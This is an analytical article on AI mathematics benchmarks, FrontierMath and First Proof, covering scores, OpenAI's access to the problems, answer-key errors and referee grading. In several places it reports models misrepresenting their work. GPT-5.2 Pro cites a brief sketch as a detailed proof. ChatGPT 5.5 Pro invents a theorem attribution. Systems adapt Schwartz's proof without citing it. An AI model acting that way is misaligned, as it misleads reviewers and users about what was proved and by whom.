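Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, when older mathematics benchmarks could no longer distinguish between the leading models. More than 60 mathematicians wrote original problems for it and kept them unpublished. The benchmark began with 300 problems in three tiers, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 量子位 (QbitAI). Tier 1 problems are about as hard as difficult undergraduate or olympiad problems but allow more advanced tools. Tier 2 problems are at the level of an advanced graduate student, and Tier 3 problems resemble the exploratory problems of an early PhD.

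Epoch AI added the 50 Tier 4 problems in July 2025. Professors and postdocs wrote most of them. Each author spent several weeks on a short research project in their own field, then condensed the result into one question whose answer a computer could check.

A system submits its answer as a short Python program that returns a number or a formula. The answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so Epoch AI estimates that the chance of guessing one at random is about zero. A right answer is therefore good evidence that the system worked it out by some method, though not necessarily with a proof.

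Terence Tao, who saw some of FrontierMath's research-level problems before its release, thought AI might take several years to solve the hardest ones. Epoch AI wrote on its website that some Tier 4 problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades. Fourteen months after Tier 4 launched, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the only problem in it that no AI had yet solved.

### From under 2% to 98%

| Date | Model | Tiers 1 to 3 | Tier 4 |
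|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best model at launch | under 2% | |
| July 2025 | Best model at the launch of Tier 4 | | about 5% |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5 | 29% | |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | | 13% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | | 31% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 52% | |
| **Corrected version, from June 2026** | | | |
| | GPT-5.5 | | about 75% |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 88% |
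| | GPT-5.6 Sol | | 83% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | | 98% |

Epoch AI ran most of these tests, but not always in the same way. It tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand through the ChatGPT website because OpenAI's API had problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. The score for GPT-5.5 Pro comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. For the corrected version, Epoch AI's scores for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, and the last two scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

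GPT-6 Astra's exact score is 97.6%, or 40 of 41 private problems. Across all models' runs, all 41 have now been solved at least once, including the one Astra missed. OpenAI reports each model's highest score at any effort setting, which slightly inflates the results. On a test this small, a one-problem difference between sources can look meaningful. For example, OpenAI puts Fable 5 at 87.8% and 量子位 puts it at 90.2%.

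The best scores in the table rose most with the switch to the corrected version, from 52% to 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and from 38% to 88% on Tier 4. The models had improved since the spring, but Epoch AI had also corrected the answer key.

### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, but the public did not know this at first. The first four versions of the paper that introduced the benchmark do not mention the company. The fifth, which acknowledges OpenAI's support, appeared on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model. A user of the forum LessWrong pointed out in a post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that the contributing mathematicians had signed confidentiality agreements and kept their problems out of email, but many of them did not know who was funding the work.

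Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied to the post, saying that this had been a mistake. He said the contract had prevented Epoch AI from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3. He confirmed that OpenAI had a large share of the problems and solutions, and said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on them.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 problems. OpenAI would have access to all the questions and solutions, except the solutions to a 50-problem set that Epoch AI was still finalising. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch AI also acknowledged that the contract had never prohibited it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor.

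Even with a promise not to train on the problems, OpenAI could still test many experimental models on the benchmark and keep whichever scored best. Balunovic and colleagues count this kind of selection as contamination. Several commenters on LessWrong worried about it more than about training.

The economist Paul Romer argued in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that even the 50 problems were not properly held out, because OpenAI would still see the questions. He thought the real test was how a model did on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen in advance. His point is sound, because a company that has a question can pay a mathematician to answer it. There is no evidence that OpenAI did so.

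Tier 4 comes closer to what Romer wanted. By the time Epoch AI published *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had the questions and solutions for 28 of the tier's 48 private problems, and Epoch AI withheld both for the other 20.

### The held-out problems as a test

If access to the problems helped OpenAI's models, they should score higher on those problems than on the held-out ones. Epoch AI made this comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro, using the version of the benchmark with the old answer key.

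| | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch AI held the solutions out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

On Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen, which is the opposite of what contamination would produce. It solved eleven of those problems and seven of the 28 whose solutions OpenAI had. A model that had memorised the 28 solutions would have got nearly all of them right. GPT-5 Pro had earlier shown the same pattern, as five of the eight Tier 4 problems it solved were in the held-out set.

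The gap on Tiers 1 to 3 is in the direction expected from contamination, but Epoch AI found that neither this gap nor the one on Tier 4 was statistically significant. If access made no difference and the two groups of problems were equally hard, chance alone would produce gaps this large about 22% of the time on Tiers 1 to 3 and about 7% of the time on Tier 4.

The test rules out wholesale memorisation but could miss a modest advantage from access. If access explained the entire ten-point gap on Tiers 1 to 3, it would have raised GPT-5.4 Pro's overall score on those tiers by about eight points, from 42% to 50%. With only 53 held-out problems, nobody could distinguish an effect of that size from chance.

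The two groups may also differ in difficulty or in the number of wrong answers in their answer keys. Running another company's model on the same split would help settle this. Anthropic and Google had access to neither group, so any gap in their models' scores between the two groups would have to come from the problems themselves.

The best reason to doubt that access explains the high scores is that Anthropic did nearly as well without it. OpenAI was the only AI company that had any of the private problems, yet Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4, ahead of both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

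### Two scores for the same model

OpenAI (2025) announced in January that o3-mini, a small reasoning model, had solved more than 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt when told to use Python. Epoch AI tested the same model at the same "high" effort setting and got 11%. According to *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025), OpenAI claimed in December 2024 that the larger o3 had scored more than 25%, but Epoch AI measured about 10% in April 2025.

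Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives possible reasons why OpenAI's scores differ from Epoch AI's. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness or let the model compute for longer. OpenAI also used an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used 290. Another possible reason for o3 is that OpenAI tested a version from before the public release.

The choice of problems can't account for the whole gap in o3-mini's scores. A score of 32% on 180 problems is about 58 solutions, and 11% of 290 is about 32. If the larger set contained the smaller one, apart from up to ten problems that Epoch AI had made public, o3-mini solved at least 48 of the 290 in OpenAI's run. It would have scored about 17% on the larger set even if it had failed every problem that OpenAI left out. The rest of the gap must come from the harness, the computation or luck, and luck alone would rarely produce a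 difference that large.

The most likely cause of the gap between OpenAI's score and Epoch AI's is that OpenAI used more computation. Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI read the model's reasoning from the high-scoring run and described it as extremely long, with the model arguing with itself and catching many of its own errors. He was fairly sure that the public could not get this performance from o3-mini. Both scores could therefore be accurate, since OpenAI's showed what the model could do with resources that only OpenAI could give it, while Epoch AI's showed roughly what a customer would get.

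An evaluator's harness can also make a model look worse than it is. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised its limit from 100,000 to 1 million tokens per problem because models were reaching the old limit more often. GPT-5 scored 25% with the old limit and 29% with the new one, but it had exceeded the old limit on only 3% of the problems, so some of that gain was probably chance.

Technical failures affect scores more on a small test. When Epoch AI ran Grok 4 on Tier 4 in July 2025, network errors and timeouts interrupted eight of the 48 problems, and Epoch AI generally counted these as wrong. Grok 4 solved one problem, for a score of 2%. If it had also solved all eight interrupted problems, it would have scored 19%. It almost certainly would not have, given its results on the other 40, but readers can't tell from the 2% score alone that a sixth of the test was interrupted.

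### Errors in 42% of the problems

When Epoch AI first released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. In October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%, but the true share was several times higher than either figure.

In January 2026, Epoch AI found a mistake in the statement of one of FrontierMath's public sample problems. Several models had been answering 281718171540, which was correct for the problem as printed but didn't match the answer key. According to 量子位, OpenAI then found more errors in the benchmark than expected while testing its own models.

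Epoch AI responded by reviewing the whole benchmark. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged suspicious problems, which mathematicians then checked. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that the AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid. The corrected version came out on 12 June 2026.

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
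|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

In all, 147 of the 350 problems (42%) had errors. At that rate, about ten of the 23 problems in the MIT competition would have been faulty.

Errors on this scale survived for so long partly because the problems were secret, so few people apart from the authors and reviewers ever worked through them. The errors also hardly affected the scores while the models were weak. If the key is wrong for 42% of problems, a system that can solve 2% of them loses less than one percentage point, while a system that can solve all of them loses 42 points. And until the models became good at the problems, their disagreements with the key weren't worth investigating.

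A perfect system would have had trouble scoring much above 60% on the old Tier 4. Epoch AI later removed seven of the 48 private problems because of serious faults and corrected another ten to twelve, leaving 29 to 31 sound problems, or 60% to 65% of the test. The system could score higher only by matching a faulty answer key, which might happen if the error was minor or if it guessed what the problem's author had meant.

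Two models of similar strength show how much this mattered. GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored 50.0% and 51.7% on the old Tiers 1 to 3. On Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro took the old version and got 38%, while GPT-5.5 took the corrected version and got about 75%. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% was 18 correct answers. If all 18 were on sound problems, and there were 29 of those, it had solved 62% of the problems that it could have got right:

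18 / 48 = 38%, but 18 / 29 = 62%

By this estimate, correcting the key would have raised GPT-5.4 Pro's score by about 24 percentage points without any change in the model, roughly two thirds of the gap between 38% and 75%. The remaining 13 percentage points could reflect a better model, a different effort setting or luck, since 75% on 41 problems is compatible with an underlying rate from about 61% to 86%. The estimate would be too high if some of the 18 answers marked correct for GPT-5.4 Pro were on faulty problems.

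The errors are also evidence that OpenAI's models had not memorised the answer key. A model that had done so would have got credit for repeating the key's wrong answers, so it could have scored well above 60% on the old version, but no OpenAI model in the table did. OpenAI also noticed how many errors there were, which would have been odd if its models had been giving the answers in the key.

The search for errors with AI models would have missed problems on which the author and the model made the same mistake, if the reviewers mainly looked where a model disagreed with the key. Models would still get credit for wrong answers on those problems. The mathematicians' review makes a large effect unlikely, and an author and a model working independently will seldom reach the same wrong twelve-digit number.

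### The 70% ceiling

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated what share of the Tier 1 to 3 problems existing models could solve with unlimited attempts. It collected 127 runs of various models, which together had solved 165 of the 290 private problems, or 57%.

GPT-5 had gained less and less from each doubling of its attempts. The second attempt added 5.4 points, while going from 16 attempts to 32 added 1.5. ChatGPT Agent showed the same pattern. Epoch AI extrapolated from these trends and estimated that unlimited further runs of the two models would add seven points. It allowed another six for all the other models, which gave a ceiling of 70%. It attributed 10 of the remaining 30 points to errors in the benchmark and considered the other 20 out of reach for current models.

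The audit later found errors in 43% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3, so the allowance of 10 points was probably too small. If the faulty problems had been as easy to get credit for as the sound ones, they would have accounted for about 13 of the 30 points above the ceiling. They were surely harder to get credit for, so their real share must have been larger. They could have accounted for all 30 points, because more than 30% of the problems were faulty.

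It is unlikely, though, that models never got credit for faulty problems. The private part of Tiers 1 to 3 had between 162 and 172 sound problems, and the models had solved 165 problems in total. If none of those 165 were faulty, the models of 2025 must have solved nearly every sound problem in the set. Yet Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model, failed 13% of the corrected problems in 2026. It is more plausible that many of the errors were mild enough for a model to reach the expected answer anyway, and that some sound problems were too hard for the models of 2025. Running GPT-5 again on the corrected problems would give a better estimate.

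The faulty keys may also have made progress look slower than it was. A system that solved every sound problem and got no credit on the others would have scored only 56% to 59% on the old Tiers 1 to 3. Three OpenAI models from the spring of 2026 scored 50.0%, 51.7% and 52.4%, which looks like a plateau, but they had little room to improve.

Epoch AI had planned to use its count of problems solved by at least one model to interpret later gains. Higher scores on those problems would mean that models were becoming more reliable, and solutions to other problems would mean that they were becoming more capable. The correction complicates this, because a model can now get credit for solving a "new" problem when earlier models' correct answers to it were marked wrong under the old key.

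### Why wrong keys mostly preserve the ranking

A wrong answer key usually costs every model the same problems. If a share e of the problems is faulty and nobody gets credit for those, a system that solves a share s of the sound problems will score

(1 − e) × s

When e is 40%, a system that solves 90% of the sound problems scores 54%, and one that solves 80% scores 48%. The better system still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from ten points to six. The effect of luck shrinks by only about 23%, so it becomes harder to tell which of two similar systems is better.

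OpenAI's figures for the old Tiers 1 to 3 fit this account. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 52.4%, GPT-5.5 51.7%, GPT-5.4 Pro 50.0%, GPT-5.4 47.6%, Claude Opus 4.7 43.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 36.9%. Although two fifths of its problems had errors, the test ranked OpenAI's models as expected, with each newer model above its predecessor and each Pro version above the standard one. People who used FrontierMath to compare models were therefore misled much less than those who read its scores as the share of research-level mathematics that AI could do.

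Corrections can change the order of models whose scores are nearly level. In January 2026 Epoch AI corrected two Tier 4 problems and adjusted earlier scores. Five settings of OpenAI models gained a point from the first correction, and two of those gained another from the second. Corrections tend to help the strongest models, because those are the ones that had found the right answer. GPT-5.2 Pro led by enough that a point or two did not change its rank. But The Decoder reported 19% for Gemini 3 Pro and 17% for GPT-5.2 at its highest effort setting, a gap that one corrected problem is enough to erase.

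Close scores have since become normal as the benchmark has saturated. GPT-6 Astra missed one problem on the corrected Tier 4 and Fable 5 missed five. If Fable 5 also missed the problem Astra missed, the two models differ on only four problems. When two equally good models differ on four problems, one of them will solve all four by chance one time in eight.

### What Tier 4 shows about research ability

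Near-perfect scores settle some doubts about the benchmark. Astra's answers now match the answer key on 40 of the 41 private problems. Since these answers are very hard to reach by chance, the matches are good evidence that both Astra and the key are right on those 40 problems.

The scores provide less information about how the models reached their answers. When Tier 4 came out, models had solved three of its problems in total, but they had relied on correct assumptions that they had not properly justified and that a researcher would have had to prove. Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier AI attempts had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was quite close to his own. His account is better evidence of mathematical ability than the extra point on the score, but it covers only one problem.

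Some problems also turned out to be easier than their authors believed. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The author hadn't known about the preprint. Epoch AI allows models to look up papers, and finding a forgotten result is a useful research skill. But the author set out to test a different skill, and a problem solved either way adds the same amount to the score.

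Every Tier 4 problem is also guaranteed to have a definite answer that somebody has already found with a few weeks' work. Mathematicians doing research have no such guarantee, and they often spend longer than that finding out whether a question is worth asking.

Models have scored far lower on open problems than on FrontierMath's Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the old version of Tier 4 but solved nothing in Epoch AI's separate collection of open problems. It made some new observations about one of them, but the problem's author had anticipated observations of that kind and considered them fairly uninteresting. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the corrected Tier 4 but solved only 3% of the 68 open Erdős problems in Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, and no other model they tested solved any.

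Astra's 3% score is still a research achievement, because mathematicians have failed to solve these problems. In the same announcement, OpenAI also published a proof, found with Astra's help, that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The previous bound, by the mathematician Julia Stadlmann, was 240.

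## First Proof: unpublished research problems graded by referees

Unlike FrontierMath, First Proof tests whether AI systems can write proofs, using problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but not yet made public. The project released three sets of ten problems, in February, June and October 2026.

Some coverage of the June results bluntly compared the AI models with people. Nature reported that the models "didn't live up to the problem-solving skills of top mathematicians", and The Aperiodical (2026), which covers mathematics news, wrote that "humans solved all problems". The second statement is true by design, because a mathematician had to have solved each of the ten problems before it could enter the test.

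### February: public problems without official grades

Eleven mathematicians posted the first ten questions on 5 February and released their solutions eight days later. Each question has a proof of about five pages or less, and most are lemmas from longer papers (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*). Anyone could try the questions with any tools, including web search. The mathematicians did not consider the set a benchmark, because it was small and they had not fixed a way to grade the answers.

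The First Proof team tested public models on the questions just before the release and got essentially correct solutions to two, questions 9 and 10. Tamara Kolda, who contributed question 10, judged the AI's solution better than her own because it needed less computation. It used an idea she hadn't thought of, but a search then found the idea in an older paper. On question 1, GPT-5.2 Pro found a very short sketch of a proof on the homepage of Martin Hairer, the question's author, and cited it as if it were a detailed proof.

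OpenAI tried all ten questions with an unreleased model still in training. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) says that at least five of the model's proofs are probably correct. OpenAI had also believed its proof for question 2 was correct, but withdrew that claim after reading the official commentary. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand parts of a proof after expert feedback, and picked the best of a few attempts for some questions. OpenAI conceded that the process was "not as clean as we would like". An early version of the model solved only questions 9 and 10, which public models had also solved, and later versions added the other likely correct proofs over several days.

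Google DeepMind's entry, Aletheia, is an agent that drafts and checks proofs using the company's Gemini models. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that they pasted in the questions unchanged and did not intervene while it worked. They ran two versions, which solved four and five questions. When they used their own expertise to choose between the versions' solutions to each question, the total rose to six. They acknowledged that letting experts choose among attempts gives a potentially huge advantage that has little to do with the AI's ability.

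One of Aletheia's six successes was also disputed. Five of seven experts accepted its solution to question 8, while the other two considered it incomplete. The experts largely agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about whether the solution's vague steps needed more than a minor revision.

Together, the companies' lists cover eight of the ten questions. This was impressive for February 2026, but both companies judged their own successes after consulting experts. The results show what AI systems could do with some human selection, but are poor evidence of what one system would do alone.

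### June: four systems and thirty referees

For the second batch, the organisers ran every system themselves (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, *First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). They gave each system ten new problems, each with a known proof of at most eight pages, and 24 hours to solve them without human help. Only publicly available models could take part, which excluded unreleased models like the one OpenAI had used in February.

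OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was given a single prompt for each problem. The other three entrants were harnesses from academic teams. ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus University) and a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro. Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its developers later reported that technical faults had corrupted parts of the run.

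The systems produced 39 solutions. Thirty specialists graded them without knowing which system had written which, with two or three referees for each solution. The editors then combined the referees' opinions into one of four grades:

- **Essentially flawless:** any remaining objections are about style.
- **Minor revisions:** the solution has a few errors that are easy to correct.
- **Major revisions:** the strategy may work, but fixing the proof would take significant work.
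- **Reject:** it isn't clear that the strategy can be saved.

The first two grades counted as a pass. When a referee was unsure whether a mathematical gap was minor, the organisers suggested treating it as minor if the referee would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it without seeing the correction. A correct and comprehensible proof could not get less than "minor revisions", however poor its writing or citations.

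| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Passed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems had a passing answer from at least one system. Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best system got "six or seven" right. ProofCouncil, the best system, passed six problems and submitted nothing for Problem 6 because of repeated errors in OpenAI's API. The organisers thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would have solved Problem 6 too, because its main model, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, got a flawless grade on that problem and ProofCouncil had done at least as well as ChatGPT on every other one.

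ProofCouncil's measured score is therefore six, and seven is an estimate of what it would have scored without the technical fault. The project implicitly used the higher figure in its October announcement, which described ProofCouncil's nine correct answers as two more than in the previous batch.

The six solutions that passed include a partial answer to Problem 3, which asks for which probabilities p a certain inequality about weighted random sums always holds. The authors had proved the inequality only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil proved it for p = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for another infinite family of values. It also found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. The referees passed the solution because it was correct and partly new, but neither the authors nor ProofCouncil fully answered the question.

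Many of the failures were hard to spot. The referees noticed that AI solutions often treated the routine steps in great detail and skimmed over the hardest one. On Problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the result in a few steps from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth. Guth's paper doesn't contain that theorem, which was almost identical to the statement the model had to prove. On Problem 5, the same model used a result that holds "almost everywhere" as if it held everywhere, an error that a non-specialist would probably miss. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, told Harvard FAS that a main finding was "how hard it is to check these solutions". Proofs in Lean would avoid much of this checking, but only for problems that somebody has translated into Lean.

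### Richard Schwartz's Möbius band problem

A Möbius band is a strip of paper with a half twist and its ends joined. If the strip is too short for its width, the paper has to pass through itself. In 1977 Benjamin Halpern and Charles Weaver conjectured that the length must be more than √3 (about 1.73) times the width. Richard Schwartz, a mathematician at Brown University, worked on the conjecture on and off for about four years and published a proof in 2025.

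Schwartz's problem for First Proof replaces the paper with a strip of triangles, each with one edge on the strip's boundary. When the strip is bent into a band in space, each triangle's boundary edge gets shorter and its other two edges get longer. The task is to prove that √3 is still the limit. Schwartz's theorem doesn't apply directly because it concerns paper, which keeps all its lengths. A solver must either find a new proof or notice that his old one is relevant and adapt it.

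The first half of his proof uses topology to show that two straight segments across the strip end up perpendicular to each other and in the same plane, without crossing. Cutting the strip along one of these segments gives a trapezoid, and comparing its shape with the positions of the two segments shows that the length must exceed √3. The second half constructs bands whose length is as close to √3 as desired, starting from a strip folded flat into a triangle.

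ProofCouncil, the UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro all passed with minor revisions, and all three adapted Schwartz's proof for the first half. ProofCouncil followed his paper line by line in places and used the same labels, B, T, D and H, but never cited it. The UCLA harness cited two older papers on Möbius bands but not his. One referee, apparently Schwartz, found it "pretty shocking that mine is not" cited; the organisers say readers can deduce the referee's identity from the review. ChatGPT cited Schwartz's paper only as background for the second half. Momus applied his theorem directly, as if the strip were paper, and the referees rejected its solution.

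Before the test, Schwartz wrote that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof could solve the problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't know it might need years. The successful systems clearly drew on that proof, so their achievement is closer to the graduate student's than to Schwartz's own. Solving the problem still required real mathematics, as Momus's failure shows. ProofCouncil's construction for the second half surprised and impressed the referees.

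The missing citations are a serious fault in a research paper. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a journal would probably have rejected ProofCouncil's solution immediately if a person had submitted it. A pass in the June test therefore means that the mathematics was correct or easy to repair, not that the solution was fit to publish.

### October: negative marks and an open-weight entrant

First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) allowed problems with known proofs of up to 12 pages. It lists five systems, again limited to public models and one run without human help. Thirty referees graded anonymised solutions, this time giving separate marks for correctness, exposition and attribution.

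| System | Developer | Main model | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Academic team | GPT-6 Astra, with others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | Academic team | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Team led by Zhengyang Zhang | Kimi K3 | 0 |

First Proof (2026) reports that at least one system solved each of the ten problems, so together the systems matched the combined authors. The organisers introduced negative marks to encourage systems to leave a problem blank instead of submitting a wrong proof. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, explain that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, with zero for a blank. A solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5.

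If a perfect proof earns 1 and a worthless one earns −1, a system should submit an answer only when it is more than 50% sure of it. Counting correct answers gives no credit for this caution. Siege declined five problems and got three of the other five right, while GPT-6 Astra answered all ten and got seven right. Their success rates on the problems they attempted, 60% and 70%, are much closer than their totals. Siege probably declined the problems it found hardest, though, so this doesn't show that the two systems are equally capable.

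Humanize used Kimi K3, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it. All its solutions had major errors. The referees judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025, which would put it at least about ten months behind. In May 2026, Epoch AI measured a lag of about four months between open-weight and closed models on general benchmarks.

Kimi K3 had also scored between 35 and 42 points on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for gold, so its zero on First Proof shows that a contest score can be a poor guide to performance on research problems. The size of the gap is less certain, because First Proof tested one open-weight model in one harness, and GPT-6 Astra could search the web while Humanize could not. A different harness might have done better or worse. The next batch, in January 2027, will test open-weight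 systems separately to find out how they fail.

ProofCouncil's citations improved but remained a weakness. In June, referees flagged missing or incorrect citations in six of its nine solutions. In October, they judged its citations adequate in seven of ten, compared with four of ten for GPT-6 Astra alone. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions still got a negative average mark for exposition.

The rise in ProofCouncil's score from six to nine is weaker evidence of progress than it looks. The October problems were different and allowed longer proofs, the grading had changed, and the technical fault in June had probably lowered its earlier score by a point. Even with equally hard problems, chance matters in tests this small. If 15 correct answers were scattered at random over 20 problems, at least nine would fall in the second ten about 15% of the time. The AI systems had almost certainly improved,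 but other benchmarks and solutions to open problems are much stronger evidence of that.

### What the harnesses added for their cost

In October, running GPT-6 Astra alone on all ten problems cost $36, while running ProofCouncil cost $1,888, or 52 times as much. ProofCouncil solved two more problems and cited the literature better.

In the June version, described in *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026), one copy of GPT-5.5 Pro wrote a proof and another criticised it. The first copy could also send questions to a council of models from three companies or have another agent run calculations. The critic remembered earlier drafts, but the harness replaced it with a fresh copy every three rounds. ProofCouncil counted a proof as finished only if a fresh critic also accepted it.

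On Problem 10, the critic that had seen earlier drafts accepted an incomplete proof seven times. The fresh critics rejected it every time, and the referees later agreed that it needed major revisions. But a fresh critic accepted a proof of Problem 8 that the referees rejected, and the critics rejected every draft for Problem 3, though the referees passed the proof.

If Problem 6 is left out, ProofCouncil also solved two more problems than its main model in June. It solved six of the other nine for about $350 each, while a single query to GPT-5.5 Pro solved four for about $12 each. But more computation and more elaborate software don't guarantee a better result. The UCLA harness spent 41 times as much as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and got passing grades on the same five problems. In October, MerLean solved only four problems, although GPT-6 Astra, one of its two models, solved seven on its own.

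Nobody has run a control experiment that spends ProofCouncil's budget on many separate queries to the main model. About 50 attempts by GPT-6 Astra might include correct proofs of the same nine problems, but the system would still have to identify them. The October version of ProofCouncil also used other strong models, including GPT-6 Astra Pro and Claude Fable 5.1, so those models may account for some of its lead.

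Later results with the same problems are not directly comparable either. Jiang and colleagues report that Ansatz, a UCLA harness, solved nine of the October problems without web access, but it solved the ninth only after the researchers lifted its time limit. A second AI model graded the answers by comparing their conclusions with the published ones, without reviewing the proofs. That check would miss an incorrect proof of a true statement, such as ChatGPT's attempt at Problem 4 in June.

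### Ten out of ten by ten different groups

The human score of ten in June combines the work of 17 named contributors, who each worked on one problem in their own field. No single mathematician would have scored ten. Larry Guth proved the result in metric geometry that all four AI systems failed to prove, but there is no reason to think he would have solved the problem on von Neumann algebras in 24 hours. OpenAI suggested a more realistic human comparison for the February questions, that an academic department with the right specialists might solve many of them in a week, but nobody has tested this.

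The authors also had much more time than the AI systems. The table gives the authors' accounts of their work on seven of the June problems.

| Problem | Human effort | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 7, combinatorial topology | 3 to 4 hours | All four |
| 1, computability theory | Several days | Three |
| 4, metric geometry | Two weeks, at a third of working time | None |
| 10, von Neumann algebras | Two or three weeks, estimated for a strong graduate student | None |
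| 5, stochastic equations | 4 to 5 weeks for a group | One |
| 6, lattice theory | 4 to 5 months for two people | Two |
| 2, Möbius bands | About four years for the original conjecture | Three |

The time people needed is a poor guide to what the AI systems could do. Problem 4 took Guth the equivalent of three or four full working days, and no system made substantial progress on it. Problem 6 took two mathematicians months, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro got a flawless grade on it for $11. This comparison somewhat overstates the AI's advantage, because the mathematicians were working on a larger conjecture and had to discover the result before they could prove it, while the systems were given the exact statement to prove.

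The rule that people must already have solved every problem favours people in another way. A mathematician who fails to prove a lemma has nothing to submit to First Proof, so the human score leaves out failures and has the same reporting bias as an AI company's list of successes. If the organisers had collected problems that an AI system had recently solved, the AI would have scored ten out of ten and mathematicians would probably have failed on some.

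The June organisers also screened candidate problems against current AI models, which lowers the AI scores. Contributors gave their problems to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a 30-minute limit, and none of the models solved any of the ten problems used in the test. The organisers discarded two other candidates because AI answers or searches showed that they followed easily from published results. If both had stayed in and ProofCouncil had solved them, it would have scored eight out of 12, or 67% instead of 60%.

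The full effect of the selection is probably larger, because the organisers had asked for problems that needed a nonstandard idea. Routine lemmas, which make up much of a mathematician's daily work, were unlikely to be included. An AI system's success rate on lemmas from ordinary papers is therefore likely to be higher than its rate on First Proof.

However, every First Proof problem had a short proof that somebody had already found, so the benchmark, like FrontierMath's Tier 4, is easier than much of research. Schmitt and colleagues also ran ProofCouncil on 30 open problems that researchers, mostly at ETH Zurich, wanted solved. They had received reviews of 21 answers when they published. Five were complete solutions, two more looked promising, and eight contained useful partial progress. The confirmed success rate of 24% is well below the 60% that the same harness scored on the June problems.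 Only part of the difference comes from the problems, because the team was still fixing and adjusting the harness during these runs.

The June results therefore support the claim that specialists had proved three results that none of four public AI systems could prove in a day, but not the broader claim that humans outperform AI. The selection of problems doesn't undermine the narrower claim, because even one such result would show that people could still do something these systems could not. By October, that claim no longer held for the systems taken together, and ProofCouncil failed on only one of the ten problems. Each batch had only ten problems, so either score could still differ noticeably from the system's true success rate.

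## Announced solutions of open problems: successes without a count of attempts

In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Within days Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists Erdős's problems, pointed out that the model had only found solutions that other people had already published. *The redemption proof*, an online article, reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing and that the executive deleted his post.

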